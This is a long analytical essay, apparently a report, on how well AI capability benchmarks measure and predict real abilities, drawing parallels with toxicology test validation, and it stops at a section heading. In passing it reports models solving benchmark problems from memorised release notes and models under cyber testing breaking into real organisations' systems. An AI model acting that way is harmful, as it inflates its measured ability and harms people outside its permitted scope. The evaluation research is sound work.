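Psychologists usually use a factor model to look for the abilities behind a set of scores. Its simplest form is *x = Lf + e*, where *x* is an AI model's list of scores, *f* is its level on a few hidden abilities, *L* is a table of how heavily each task depends on each ability, and *e* is the error specific to each task, such as from a confusing answer format. *L* should show that tasks meant to measure an ability depend on it more than tasks meant to measure something else.

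When fitted to the leaderboard data, this statistical model produced one dominant ability that rose with the size of the AI model and accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in 2024 and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is mainly a proxy for size. A rival method, observational scaling laws, reduces the scores to a few components and uses them to predict scores on other tasks. It does not account for error in individual tasks, and its largest component also tracked model size.

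Kearns's structured capabilities model lets each hidden ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size affects scores only through these abilities, and each task keeps its own error. Kearns also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The dominant factor then disappeared, and three abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They look roughly like simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps.

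This separation is only partial, because all three abilities still rise with size. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out of the model, he found almost the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling seems to have removed the dominant factor, while including size had a smaller effect. It improved the balance between fit and simplicity on two standard criteria but made the fit slightly worse.

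Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating the abilities from the other 18 subtasks, and using the weakest 80% of results on the hidden subtask to predict the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other scores clearly beat size alone, so the subtasks share information beyond size. The evidence that the structured model beats scaling laws is much weaker. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask on ordering events in time.

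Nobody can yet run this analysis on tests of hacking ability. It would require running many models on several hacking tests and several unrelated ones, but evaluators have tested only a handful of models on a cyber range like AISI's. Leading companies also seldom publish the size of their models.

### What auditors found when they checked the answers

All of this assumes that the scoring is correct, but in 2026 two organisations reviewed three of the best-known benchmarks problem by problem and found that it was often wrong.

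SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests, taken from the project's own repair, check whether the fix works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove bad problems, and had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

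The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a correct fix failed unless the model happened to use that name. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that wasn't in the description. In one problem, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

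These faults make models look less capable than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that makes them look more capable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes for the later version of the software. The score on such a problem partly measures memory of the project's history.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A parallel review, with five engineers per problem, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. The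 share could be higher, because neither review examined the problems that the filter had passed.

Some of the faults inflate the models' scores. The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and such tests can pass an incomplete fix. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken problems, a model would have to pass more than a quarter of them to reach 80.3%.

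The third case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts and run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and treated 10% as a conservative assumption. By May 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

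FrontierMath scores rose after the correction, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described "a significant increase in AI math capabilities", although part of that increase came from a better answer key. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that Epoch found the ranking of models much the same as before. If so, the old version ranked models reasonably well but gave poor estimates of how good each one was.

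Errors of this kind distort scores more as models improve. A wrong answer key barely lowers the score of a model that would fail most problems anyway. Once a model can solve nearly all the sound problems, most of its remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark, and progress seems to stall. OpenAI began its first audit because the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

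In toxicology, the nearest equivalent to a benchmark that misgrades answers would be an instrument that gives wrong readings of the cells. A laboratory can catch that by testing a chemical whose effect it already knows. In principle, the benchmark builders could have done the same by having a skilled engineer solve every problem from the description alone, though this would have been slow and expensive. For dangerous capabilities, rejecting correct answers is the more worrying error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI notes that forecasting software engineering ability is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so these errors could have affected safety decisions.

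Even with a correct answer key, FrontierMath would cover only part of mathematics. A forum post, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, points out that the benchmark only includes problems whose answer is a number or another easily checked expression. Much of mathematicians' work is proving things, and a model might find the right number without being able to prove it is right. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer benchmark of 68 problems on which models have to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. This covers more of mathematics, but someone has to translate each problem into Lean, and Epoch warns that some translations may contain mistakes.

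### Which parts of a cyber attack does a cyber range cover?

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has a more concrete subject than "reasoning" or "mathematics", so its coverage is easier to check. The table compares the main parts of a criminal attack on a company with the published descriptions of the network.

| Part of the attack | In "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|
| Choosing a victim and learning about it | Omitted; AISI supplies the target |
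| Getting in through a technical weakness | Covered; the agent starts without login details |
| Getting in by deceiving an employee | Omitted; there are no real employees |
| Stealing credentials and moving between machines | Covered |
| Keeping a long series of actions on track | Covered, over 32 steps |
| Avoiding notice | Omitted; nobody defends the network |
| Collecting a ransom and hiding the money | Omitted |
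| Helping a human attacker who gets stuck | Omitted; the agent works alone |

The range covers the technical core of an attack well, but its omissions can bias the result in either direction. It has no defenders, which makes the test easier than a real attack, so a success may overstate the danger. Deceiving employees might be the agent's easiest way in, and the range has none, so a failure may understate the danger. An evaluator therefore can't correct for these omissions by lowering every score.

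A written test of biological knowledge leaves out more of the real task than a hacking simulation does. Hackers do most of their work at a keyboard, so a simulation can include it. Someone making a biological weapon would have to obtain materials, keep cultures alive and notice when something in the laboratory has gone wrong, and a written test involves none of this work.

### Should anyone use human tests on models?

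Examiners have long accepted the same gap when they test people. A person who passes a difficult virology exam has usually spent years in laboratories, so an employer can infer some practical skill from the result even though no question requires it. A language model can pass without any laboratory experience, so its result is weaker evidence of practical skill.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection. Psychologists and educators design a test for a particular population, try it on a sample, and keep the questions that behave as their theory predicts. The meaning of a score depends on that work. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a language model with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

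They want testers to check for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers from different groups who have the same level of the underlying trait have the same chances of getting any particular score. In symbols, *F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)*, where *X* is the set of answers, *ξ* the trait, *y* its level, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of answers. If the condition fails, either the test is faulty or the trait is different in the groups.

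Personality tests show how easily an evaluation can fail to measure what it names without anyone noticing. These tests include reversed items, so agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" push the score in opposite directions. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. A researcher comparing averages would conclude that the model has a human-like personality.

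The problem also arises in comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A company can raise its model's average score by training it further on legal texts, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call the model more intelligent as a result. A toxicologist would ask whether the model is still within the test's applicability domain.

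A good reply is that evaluators can define a capability for models without borrowing a human trait. Sühr and colleagues themselves suggest looking for the dimensions along which models differ, some of which might be meaningless when applied to people. Kearns similarly argues for working "bottom-up" from how models perform. There is some evidence that starting from human theory works badly. Freiesleben's proposed network for reasoning begins with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but when Ilić and Gignac sorted the leaderboard's tests by that theory and fitted a statistical model to the results of 591 language models, they could not get an acceptable fit. Their tests may have been too crude to show the structure, so this evidence is not conclusive.

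Besides varying one detail of a test, such as the order of the answers, AI evaluators can train two models on the same material before comparing them, so that a difference in scores does not simply reflect different training data. Psychologists cannot control their subjects' prior learning in this way.

Defenders of ordinary benchmarks argue instead that nobody needs a theory of the trait as long as the ranking of models is dependable. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two famous image-recognition benchmarks, the models ranked in much the same order, though their accuracy changed considerably. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on the same data. A dependable ranking helps a company choose between two products, but a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know its level of capability, because a model ranked second at hacking may still be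 able to break into a hospital's computer systems.

The objection to human tests is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for intelligence or personality, because control of a network is the same outcome whether a person or a program achieves it. The objection applies again when an evaluator interprets the result by comparing the model with people, for instance by calling it "expert-level" because it outscored experts on an exam. The evaluator would do better to report what the model did, with which tools and at what token budget.

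It is still unclear which models the definition applies to. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or, because its answers vary with its instructions, as a population. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. About 4,500 appear on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, but many are adaptations of a few originals. If models change too quickly for anyone to define the population, Sühr and colleagues think the field will need measurement methods that don't require a defined population.

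## Do evaluation scores predict what models do outside the test?

Whatever a benchmark measures, a regulator can ask whether its scores correlate with what models do in the world. Toxicologists call the equivalent property of a toxicity test its predictive capacity. The standard way to measure it is to run the test on chemicals whose effects are already known, count the right and wrong answers, and report a few percentages. AI evaluators could use the same calculations today, but finding cases with known answers is harder than doing the calculations, and toxicologists have more trouble with it than one might expect.

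### Sixty chemicals

The OECD asks anyone who submits a new test to report how accurate it is. For tests that give a yes-or-no answer, toxicologists usually report accuracy as a set of percentages called Cooper statistics. Suppose a laboratory has a new test that labels chemicals toxic or harmless, and tries it on 30 chemicals known to be toxic and 30 known to be harmless.

| | Test result: toxic | Test result: harmless | Total |
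|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Harmless chemicals | 6 | 24 | 30 |

- Sensitivity is the share of toxic chemicals that the test catches, here 27 out of 30, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless chemicals that the test clears, here 24 out of 30, or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all chemicals that the test gets right, here 51 out of 60, or 85%.

These estimates are rough because they are based on so few chemicals. A test that catches 27 out of 30 could plausibly have a true sensitivity from about 74% to 97%.

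Laboratories measure sensitivity and specificity on chemicals whose effects are already known, but a regulator has a test result for a chemical whose effects are unknown. She needs the positive predictive value, the share of chemicals with a toxic result that really are toxic, and the negative predictive value, the share with a harmless result that really are harmless. In the invented study these are 27 out of 33 (82%) and 24 out of 27 (89%). These values hold only if half of all chemicals are toxic, because the laboratory chose equal numbers of toxic and harmless chemicals.

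Now suppose that only 5% of chemicals are toxic, and the regulator tests 1,000. The test catches 45 of the 50 toxic ones, but it also flags 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 235 flagged chemicals are toxic, a positive predictive value of about 19%. The test's error rates are the same as before, but there are now so many harmless chemicals that false positives outnumber true positives.

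The positive predictive value is *Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))*, where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is prevalence (the share of chemicals that are toxic). In its glossary, the OECD lists only sensitivity and prevalence as factors, but specificity matters most when toxic chemicals are rare. In the example, perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only from 19% to 21%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 83%.

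Real prevalence varies with the type of harm. *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) reports that companies labelled 21% of the substances in European safety files as causes of skin allergy. The table shows how useful the invented test would be at this prevalence and some others.

| Share of chemicals that are toxic | Toxic results that are right | Harmless results that are right |
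|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 99% |
| 21% | 54% | 97% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% |

Accuracy can mislead for the same reason. If 5% of chemicals are toxic, a test that calls every chemical harmless is 95% accurate, while the invented test is about 80% accurate. Toxicologists therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for the first test and 85% for the invented one.

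### How often does an animal test agree with itself?

All of these percentages depend on the labels "toxic" and "harmless" being correct. The labels usually come from an older animal test, which is also sometimes wrong.

The Draize test, in use since 1944, is still the reference method for eye damage. A technician puts a substance into the eyes of white rabbits, scores the damage to several parts of the eye, and checks for up to 21 days whether it heals. Companies often file several Draize studies of the same substance with the European Chemicals Agency. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, used these files to compare results for 491 substances and find out how often studies of the same substance agree.

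A substance that did not irritate the eyes in one study had a 94% chance of the same result in another. A severe irritant had only about a 73% chance of the same result, and a 10% chance of being found non-irritant. Milder results were even less reproducible, and the most likely outcome of a repeat study was "non-irritant". Of 86 substances with at least one result in the mildest irritant category, 77 also had at least one non-irritant result.

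These figures are approximate. Luechtefeld and colleagues extracted the categories from free text with software, which worked for fewer than half of the 1,279 substances with repeat studies. Companies may be more likely to repeat a study when the first result looks wrong, which would make the Draize test seem less consistent than it is. Some of the disagreement may come from how laboratories ran the studies. The *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* includes Draize studies that laboratories stopped early because the damage was already severe, so nobody knows whether those eyes would have healed.

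Tests for skin allergy seem somewhat more consistent. Luechtefeld and colleagues found that, in the European files, repeated local lymph node assays in mice gave the same result 89% of the time. The assay agrees with an older guinea pig test about as often. *Prediction of Skin Sensitization with a Particle Swarm Optimized Support Vector Machine* reports that the two tests gave different results for 10 of 92 compounds.

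Other estimates are lower. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* cites a smaller study that found only 77% reproducibility for skin allergy. It also reports that several standard animal tests reproduce their own results with an average balanced accuracy of 81%, based on 350 to 700 chemicals for each type of harm. A finding of toxicity was repeated only 69% of the time. The choice of estimate can decide an argument about replacing animal tests. *Application of Defined Approaches to Assess Skin Sensitization Potency of Isothiazolinone Compounds* describes three non-animal tests as more reproducible than animal tests because their results repeat at least 80% of the time. That is true if the animal tests are 77% reproducible, but may not be if they are 89% reproducible.

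An inconsistent reference test limits how well any new test can appear to perform. Luechtefeld and colleagues conclude from the 89% figure that no alternative can be expected to do better than this in a direct comparison with the mouse test, which is a little too strong. Suppose that each run of the mouse test gives the true answer with probability *r*, that runs are independent, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *r² + (1 − r)²*. If that is 0.89, *r* is about 0.94. A new test that was always right would therefore match a single mouse result about 94% of the time, and one as error-prone as the mouse test would match it 89% of the time. The real limit will be different because the mouse test's errors are not equally likely in both directions. In one analysis that *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*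 cites, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless substances that it flags) was 14–20%, and its false-negative rate (the share of harmful ones that it misses) was only 4–5%.

Still, a regulator who demanded 98% agreement with single mouse results would be requiring the new test to reproduce the mouse test's errors. One remedy is to repeat the mouse test. On the same assumptions, the majority result of three mouse studies would be right about 99% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if mice consistently react differently from people. In that case, a new test that predicted human allergies better would look worse, because it would disagree with the mice more often.

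### What could an AI score be checked against?

An AI version of the 60-chemical table would list models instead of chemicals. Each model would have an evaluation score, and a cut-off, chosen as part of the prediction model, would sort the scores into "capable" and "not capable". The table would also show whether each model really had the capability, as established by other means. Evaluators have plenty of scores but very little of this independent evidence.

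An answer key shows only whether a model's answers in the test are correct, so it can't show whether the score predicts what the model does elsewhere. About a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared one benchmark with another. Agreement between benchmarks is encouraging, but both could be wrong about what happens outside the test, just as results in mice and guinea pigs could agree and both be wrong about people. Evaluators need to compare scores with an outcome outside the test, such as whether people with a model's help manage something that they otherwise couldn't, whether a software project accepts the model's code, or whether the model gets into a real network.

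Even with good data on outcomes, the predictive values would shift more for AI than they do for chemicals. The share of industrial substances that cause skin allergies probably changes slowly, but the share of new models with a particular dangerous ability could go from almost none to most within a few years. Suppose an evaluation has the sensitivity and specificity of the invented toxicity test. When 5% of models have the ability, most positive results are false, but 99% of the models that pass lack the ability. When 80% have it, nearly all positive results are correct, but a third of the models that pass have the ability. A regulator who learned to trust passing results in the early years would be misled later, even though the evaluation had not changed.

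### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on outcomes in biology comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers call this effect uplift. In most earlier public studies, participants wrote plans. The few studies done in a laboratory were short or had ten or fewer participants.

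The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. A computer then assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

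The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measure a quantity of RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocols. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each had come from.

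The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completion of the three middle tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that the group with models succeeded more often.

| Task | Success rate with models divided by rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
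| Keeping cells alive | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three middle tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit is in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

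The intervals are wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

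Hong and colleagues therefore did two further analyses. The first pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The second counted how many steps of each task people completed. The group with models was ahead at all 22 steps except the last step of cloning. So models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not noticeably more people finished.

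The combined evidence suggests a modest benefit but is too weak to rule out a doubling. As with AISI's cyber range, the result looks different depending on whether one counts completed steps or full completions.

### Why did written tests suggest more?

Hong and colleagues chose the models because they did well on written biology tests, including ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a set of cloning problems. The best models were already outperforming experts on such tests, and many people expected that to carry over into the laboratory. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the main sequence. The predicted ratio between the groups, a little over two, is within the trial's margin of error. But only 4 of the 77 people with models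 succeeded, about 5%, which is far below the predicted 27%.

Cloning gives the most direct comparison between written tests and laboratory work, because the models were chosen partly for their scores on cloning problems. In the trial, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but requested the right materials about as often. Cloning was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models did worse, though only slightly.

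Hong and colleagues suggest two main explanations. One is that the written tests measure something else, because experts write the questions in technical language. An expert can also recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, which a beginner often can't do. The other is that some of what a beginner needs may not be in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video makes it easier to learn what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

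The other explanation is poor elicitation. An evaluator running a written test tries to get the best out of a model, but a beginner may not know how. For example, about 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at keeping cells alive. This counts only somewhat against the elicitation explanation, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

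If the tests leave out what makes laboratory work hard, a higher score on them will be weak evidence of greater uplift. If instead beginners use models badly, uplift could rise quickly without any change in the scores, as people get more practice or companies build tools that guide them.

The trial has its own limits as a reference standard. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was run only once, at one site, like one Draize study of one substance, so the reproducibility of such trials will be unknown until someone repeats it with similar models.

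The trial also can't show whether models with higher written scores give more help, because participants could use any model from the three companies and switch between them. A trial that assigned models of different strengths to different groups could test this and would be the closest equivalent to the 60-chemical study, but it would be extremely expensive at 300 people per group. Counting completed steps would probably allow smaller groups, since it gives some information about every participant, not just the few who finish.

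### Code and computer networks

Outcomes are easier to collect for software. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the official code, and they may reject a fix that passes every test because it is hard to read or makes later changes harder. Evaluators could give maintainers fixes that had passed the tests, without telling them that a model wrote them, and ask which they would merge. The share they accepted would be the positive predictive value of the tests.

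The batch should also include human-written fixes that the project accepted at the time. Maintainers are an imperfect reference standard too, because they disagree with one another and may change their minds. If they now rejected a fifth of those human fixes, they would also reject about a fifth of equally good fixes from a model, and those rejections should not count against the model or the tests. The batch should also include some fixes that failed the tests, because audits of SWE-bench found that its tests often reject correct work. Without these, a study could estimate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity.

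There is some reason to expect a gap between test scores and results outside the test in AI as well. Hong and colleagues note that randomised trials in software development, education and political persuasion have often produced results that were surprising given the benchmarks.

For hacking, a planned comparison would need companies that agree to let models attack them. Some unplanned evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models undergoing cyber tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. These incidents show that hacking ability can carry over from tests to real networks, but not how often such attacks would succeed.

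### When there are no reference data

Nobody can deliberately collect reference data on the worst outcomes. For toxicity tests without adequate reference data, the OECD advises weighing all the available information and reviewing the test periodically. Its examples are its standard studies of harm to unborn animals and of damage to the nervous system, which are reliable but whose relevance toxicologists have only partly checked.

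For an evaluation of biological weapons risk, this would mean combining written test scores with laboratory trials on harmless procedures, expert opinion about what the trials leave out, and any known cases of misuse. Each kind of evidence would limit what an evaluator could conclude from the others. A high score on a virology test would support the claim that a model has the knowledge, but Hong and colleagues' trial would be a reason not to infer a large uplift for beginners, at least for models from mid-2025. Neither would be much evidence of how much a model helps trained biologists, so an evaluator would have to leave that question open or arrange a trial with them.

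The OECD also recommends judging carefully whether to produce more reference data when there are too few suitable chemicals, partly to spare animals. AI evaluators face a similar choice about whether to run a trial. Trials are expensive and take many weeks of people's time, and realistic ones teach participants skills that could be misused. A trial is probably worthwhile for a capability that would trigger expensive safeguards, but not for every new model.

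The OECD's paragraph on missing reference data gives no schedule for reviewing a test. Yearly reviews would probably be too slow for AI. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and they published the results six months after it ended. An evaluator could instead review a test whenever there is a new trial, or when a change might close the gap between written answers and laboratory work. Hong and colleagues name some possible changes, including augmented reality that shows people what to do and models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

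## Do repeated runs and different evaluators get the same result?

An AI score, like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, is more credible once somebody has reproduced it, and most scores are much easier to check than an eight-week trial. According to the OECD, toxicologists who study harm to wildlife have for decades organised "ring tests", in which several laboratories follow one procedure and compare their results.

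How demanding such a check is depends on what changes between one result and the next.

| What changes | In toxicity testing | In AI capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance | Repeatability | Another run of the same model with the same setup |
| Date, staff and materials | Reproducibility over time in one laboratory | The same team reruns the evaluation after a software update or a change of staff |
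| The laboratory | Reproducibility between laboratories | An independent evaluator runs it |
| Who judges the outcome | Agreement between observers | Different people, or a person and a model, grade the same answers |

Repeated runs of the same AI model can give different results because the model chooses its words partly at random. A model that breaks into a network in one run may fail in the next, even if nothing is wrong with the test. Evaluators can therefore expect success rates to agree, but not individual runs. Toxicologists see similar variation, since a dose that harms half the animals in a group doesn't harm the same half every time.

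### A test that worked in one laboratory

The MCF-7 test uses breast-cancer cells to detect chemicals that act like oestrogen. Its validation study shows that a method can do well at one level of reliability and fail at the next. NICEATM, a US government centre for alternatives to animal tests, organised the study with its Japanese and Korean counterparts. Three laboratories took part: that of CertiChem, the test's developer, in Texas; the Hiyoshi Corporation's in Japan; and the Korea Food and Drug Administration's. Harrill dates the study from 2004 to 2011. CertiChem says it nominated the method for validation in June 2004, but NICEATM's *Pre-Screen Evaluation* (2006) gives June 2005.

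In one version of the method, the laboratory adds a chemical to the cells and measures the DNA in each well to see whether the cells have multiplied, as they would with oestrogen. In the other, it also adds oestrogen and checks whether the chemical blocks its effect. A confirmation test then checks whether a positive result comes from the oestrogen receptor. CertiChem sent the other laboratories frozen cells and serum from its own stock, and they bought the remaining materials themselves.

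NICEATM's *Draft Validation Study Report* (2012) gives the results.

| | Chemicals that act like oestrogen | Chemicals that block oestrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Same result every time, CertiChem | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Same result every time, Hiyoshi | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Same result every time, Korean agency | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| All three laboratories agree | 19 of 26 (73%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
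| Correct, CertiChem | 17 of 17 | 13 of 13 |
| Correct, Hiyoshi | 16 of 17 | 9 of 13 |
| Correct, Korean agency | 15 of 17 | 8 of 13 |

In the first version, each laboratory got the same result for a chemical every time it repeated the test, yet the three laboratories disagreed about more than a quarter of the chemicals. Repeating the test in only one laboratory would not have revealed this disagreement. The second version was worse. The laboratories agreed on 14 chemicals and found all of them inactive, so no chemical was identified as a blocker by all three.

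The confirmation test made the second version harder to trust. It contradicted the earlier result for 38 of the 65 chemicals retested at CertiChem and 16 of the 21 retested at the Korean agency. Each laboratory ran it only once per chemical, so nobody had measured the repeatability of the step that often decided the final answer. An AI developer would take the same risk by running a benchmark many times and then making a decision about safeguards after one elaborate final test.

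Before the study's results were in, *A robotic MCF-7:WS8 cell proliferation assay*, by Casey, Yang and colleagues, presented only CertiChem's results and described the test as repeatable, reproducible and at least as accurate as methods that US regulators and the OECD had accepted. Most of the team worked for CertiChem. Many AI capability scores likewise come from evaluations that have been run only by the organisation that built them.

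Harrill blames a difference in procedure that looked minor, and other work on cells shows that small differences can affect results. The HMS LINCS Center, a Harvard Medical School group, compared drug responses in cells across several research centres. Some centres counted the cells directly and others used a chemical signal as a substitute, and the group found that switching between these methods affected the result. Uneven growth at the edges of the plates, pipetting errors and differences in data handling also contributed.

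### How much agreement is enough?

Toxicologists set reproducibility targets separately for each kind of test. The OECD's *Performance standards* for a skin test list 12 reference chemicals and the target values for reproducibility that a similar new test must reach. The OECD has equivalent standards for tests of whether a chemical binds to proteins. Only after reviewing a new test of this kind against those standards does it guarantee that member countries will accept the test's data.

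As a rough comparison, the paper on isothiazolinones discussed earlier reports that three non-animal tests for skin allergy give the same result when repeated at least 80% of the time, and estimates for the mouse test range from 77% to 89%. The MCF-7 test's figures of 73% and 54% are lower, but they count only the cases in which all three laboratories agreed. When three laboratories each give a yes or no result, at least two must agree, so 73% agreement among all three means that pairs of laboratories agreed about 82% of the time on average. By the same calculation, pairs agreed about 69% of the time on the version for blockers. Anyone who sets a target for AI evaluators should say whether it refers to agreement among all of them or between pairs.

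AI evaluations have no comparable target. Such a target would have to apply to rates or decisions instead of single results. For example, it could require two evaluators who test the same model to agree at least 80% of the time on whether it crosses a danger threshold.

### Ten attempts at a company network

On "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

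A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap a great deal. If both versions had a true rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

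To have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that could take more than four billion tokens per version. The comparison may not matter much for a model that an attacker could run repeatedly, because ten attempts at a 30% success rate give about a 97% chance of at least one success.

These intervals also account only for random variation between runs. "The Last Ones" is a single network, and a model that finishes it 30% of the time might do much better or worse on another network.

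The research organisation METR publishes estimates of a model's time horizon, which depend more heavily on the choice of tasks. The time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as *P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*, where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon (the task length at which *P* is one half) and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Toxicologists fit similar curves to find the concentration at which a chemical has half its maximum effect, and they have trouble when that concentration is higher than any they tested. METR has the same trouble with the strongest models because it has few tasks long enough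 to make them fail. Its estimates of their horizons therefore depend on a handful of results, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task groups, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The estimate can move by many hours if a sample leaves out a few long tasks. The upper end of the interval is about six and a half times the lower end. More runs on the existing tasks would narrow the interval only a little, while new tasks that take a person several days would help far more.

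### Where the variation comes from

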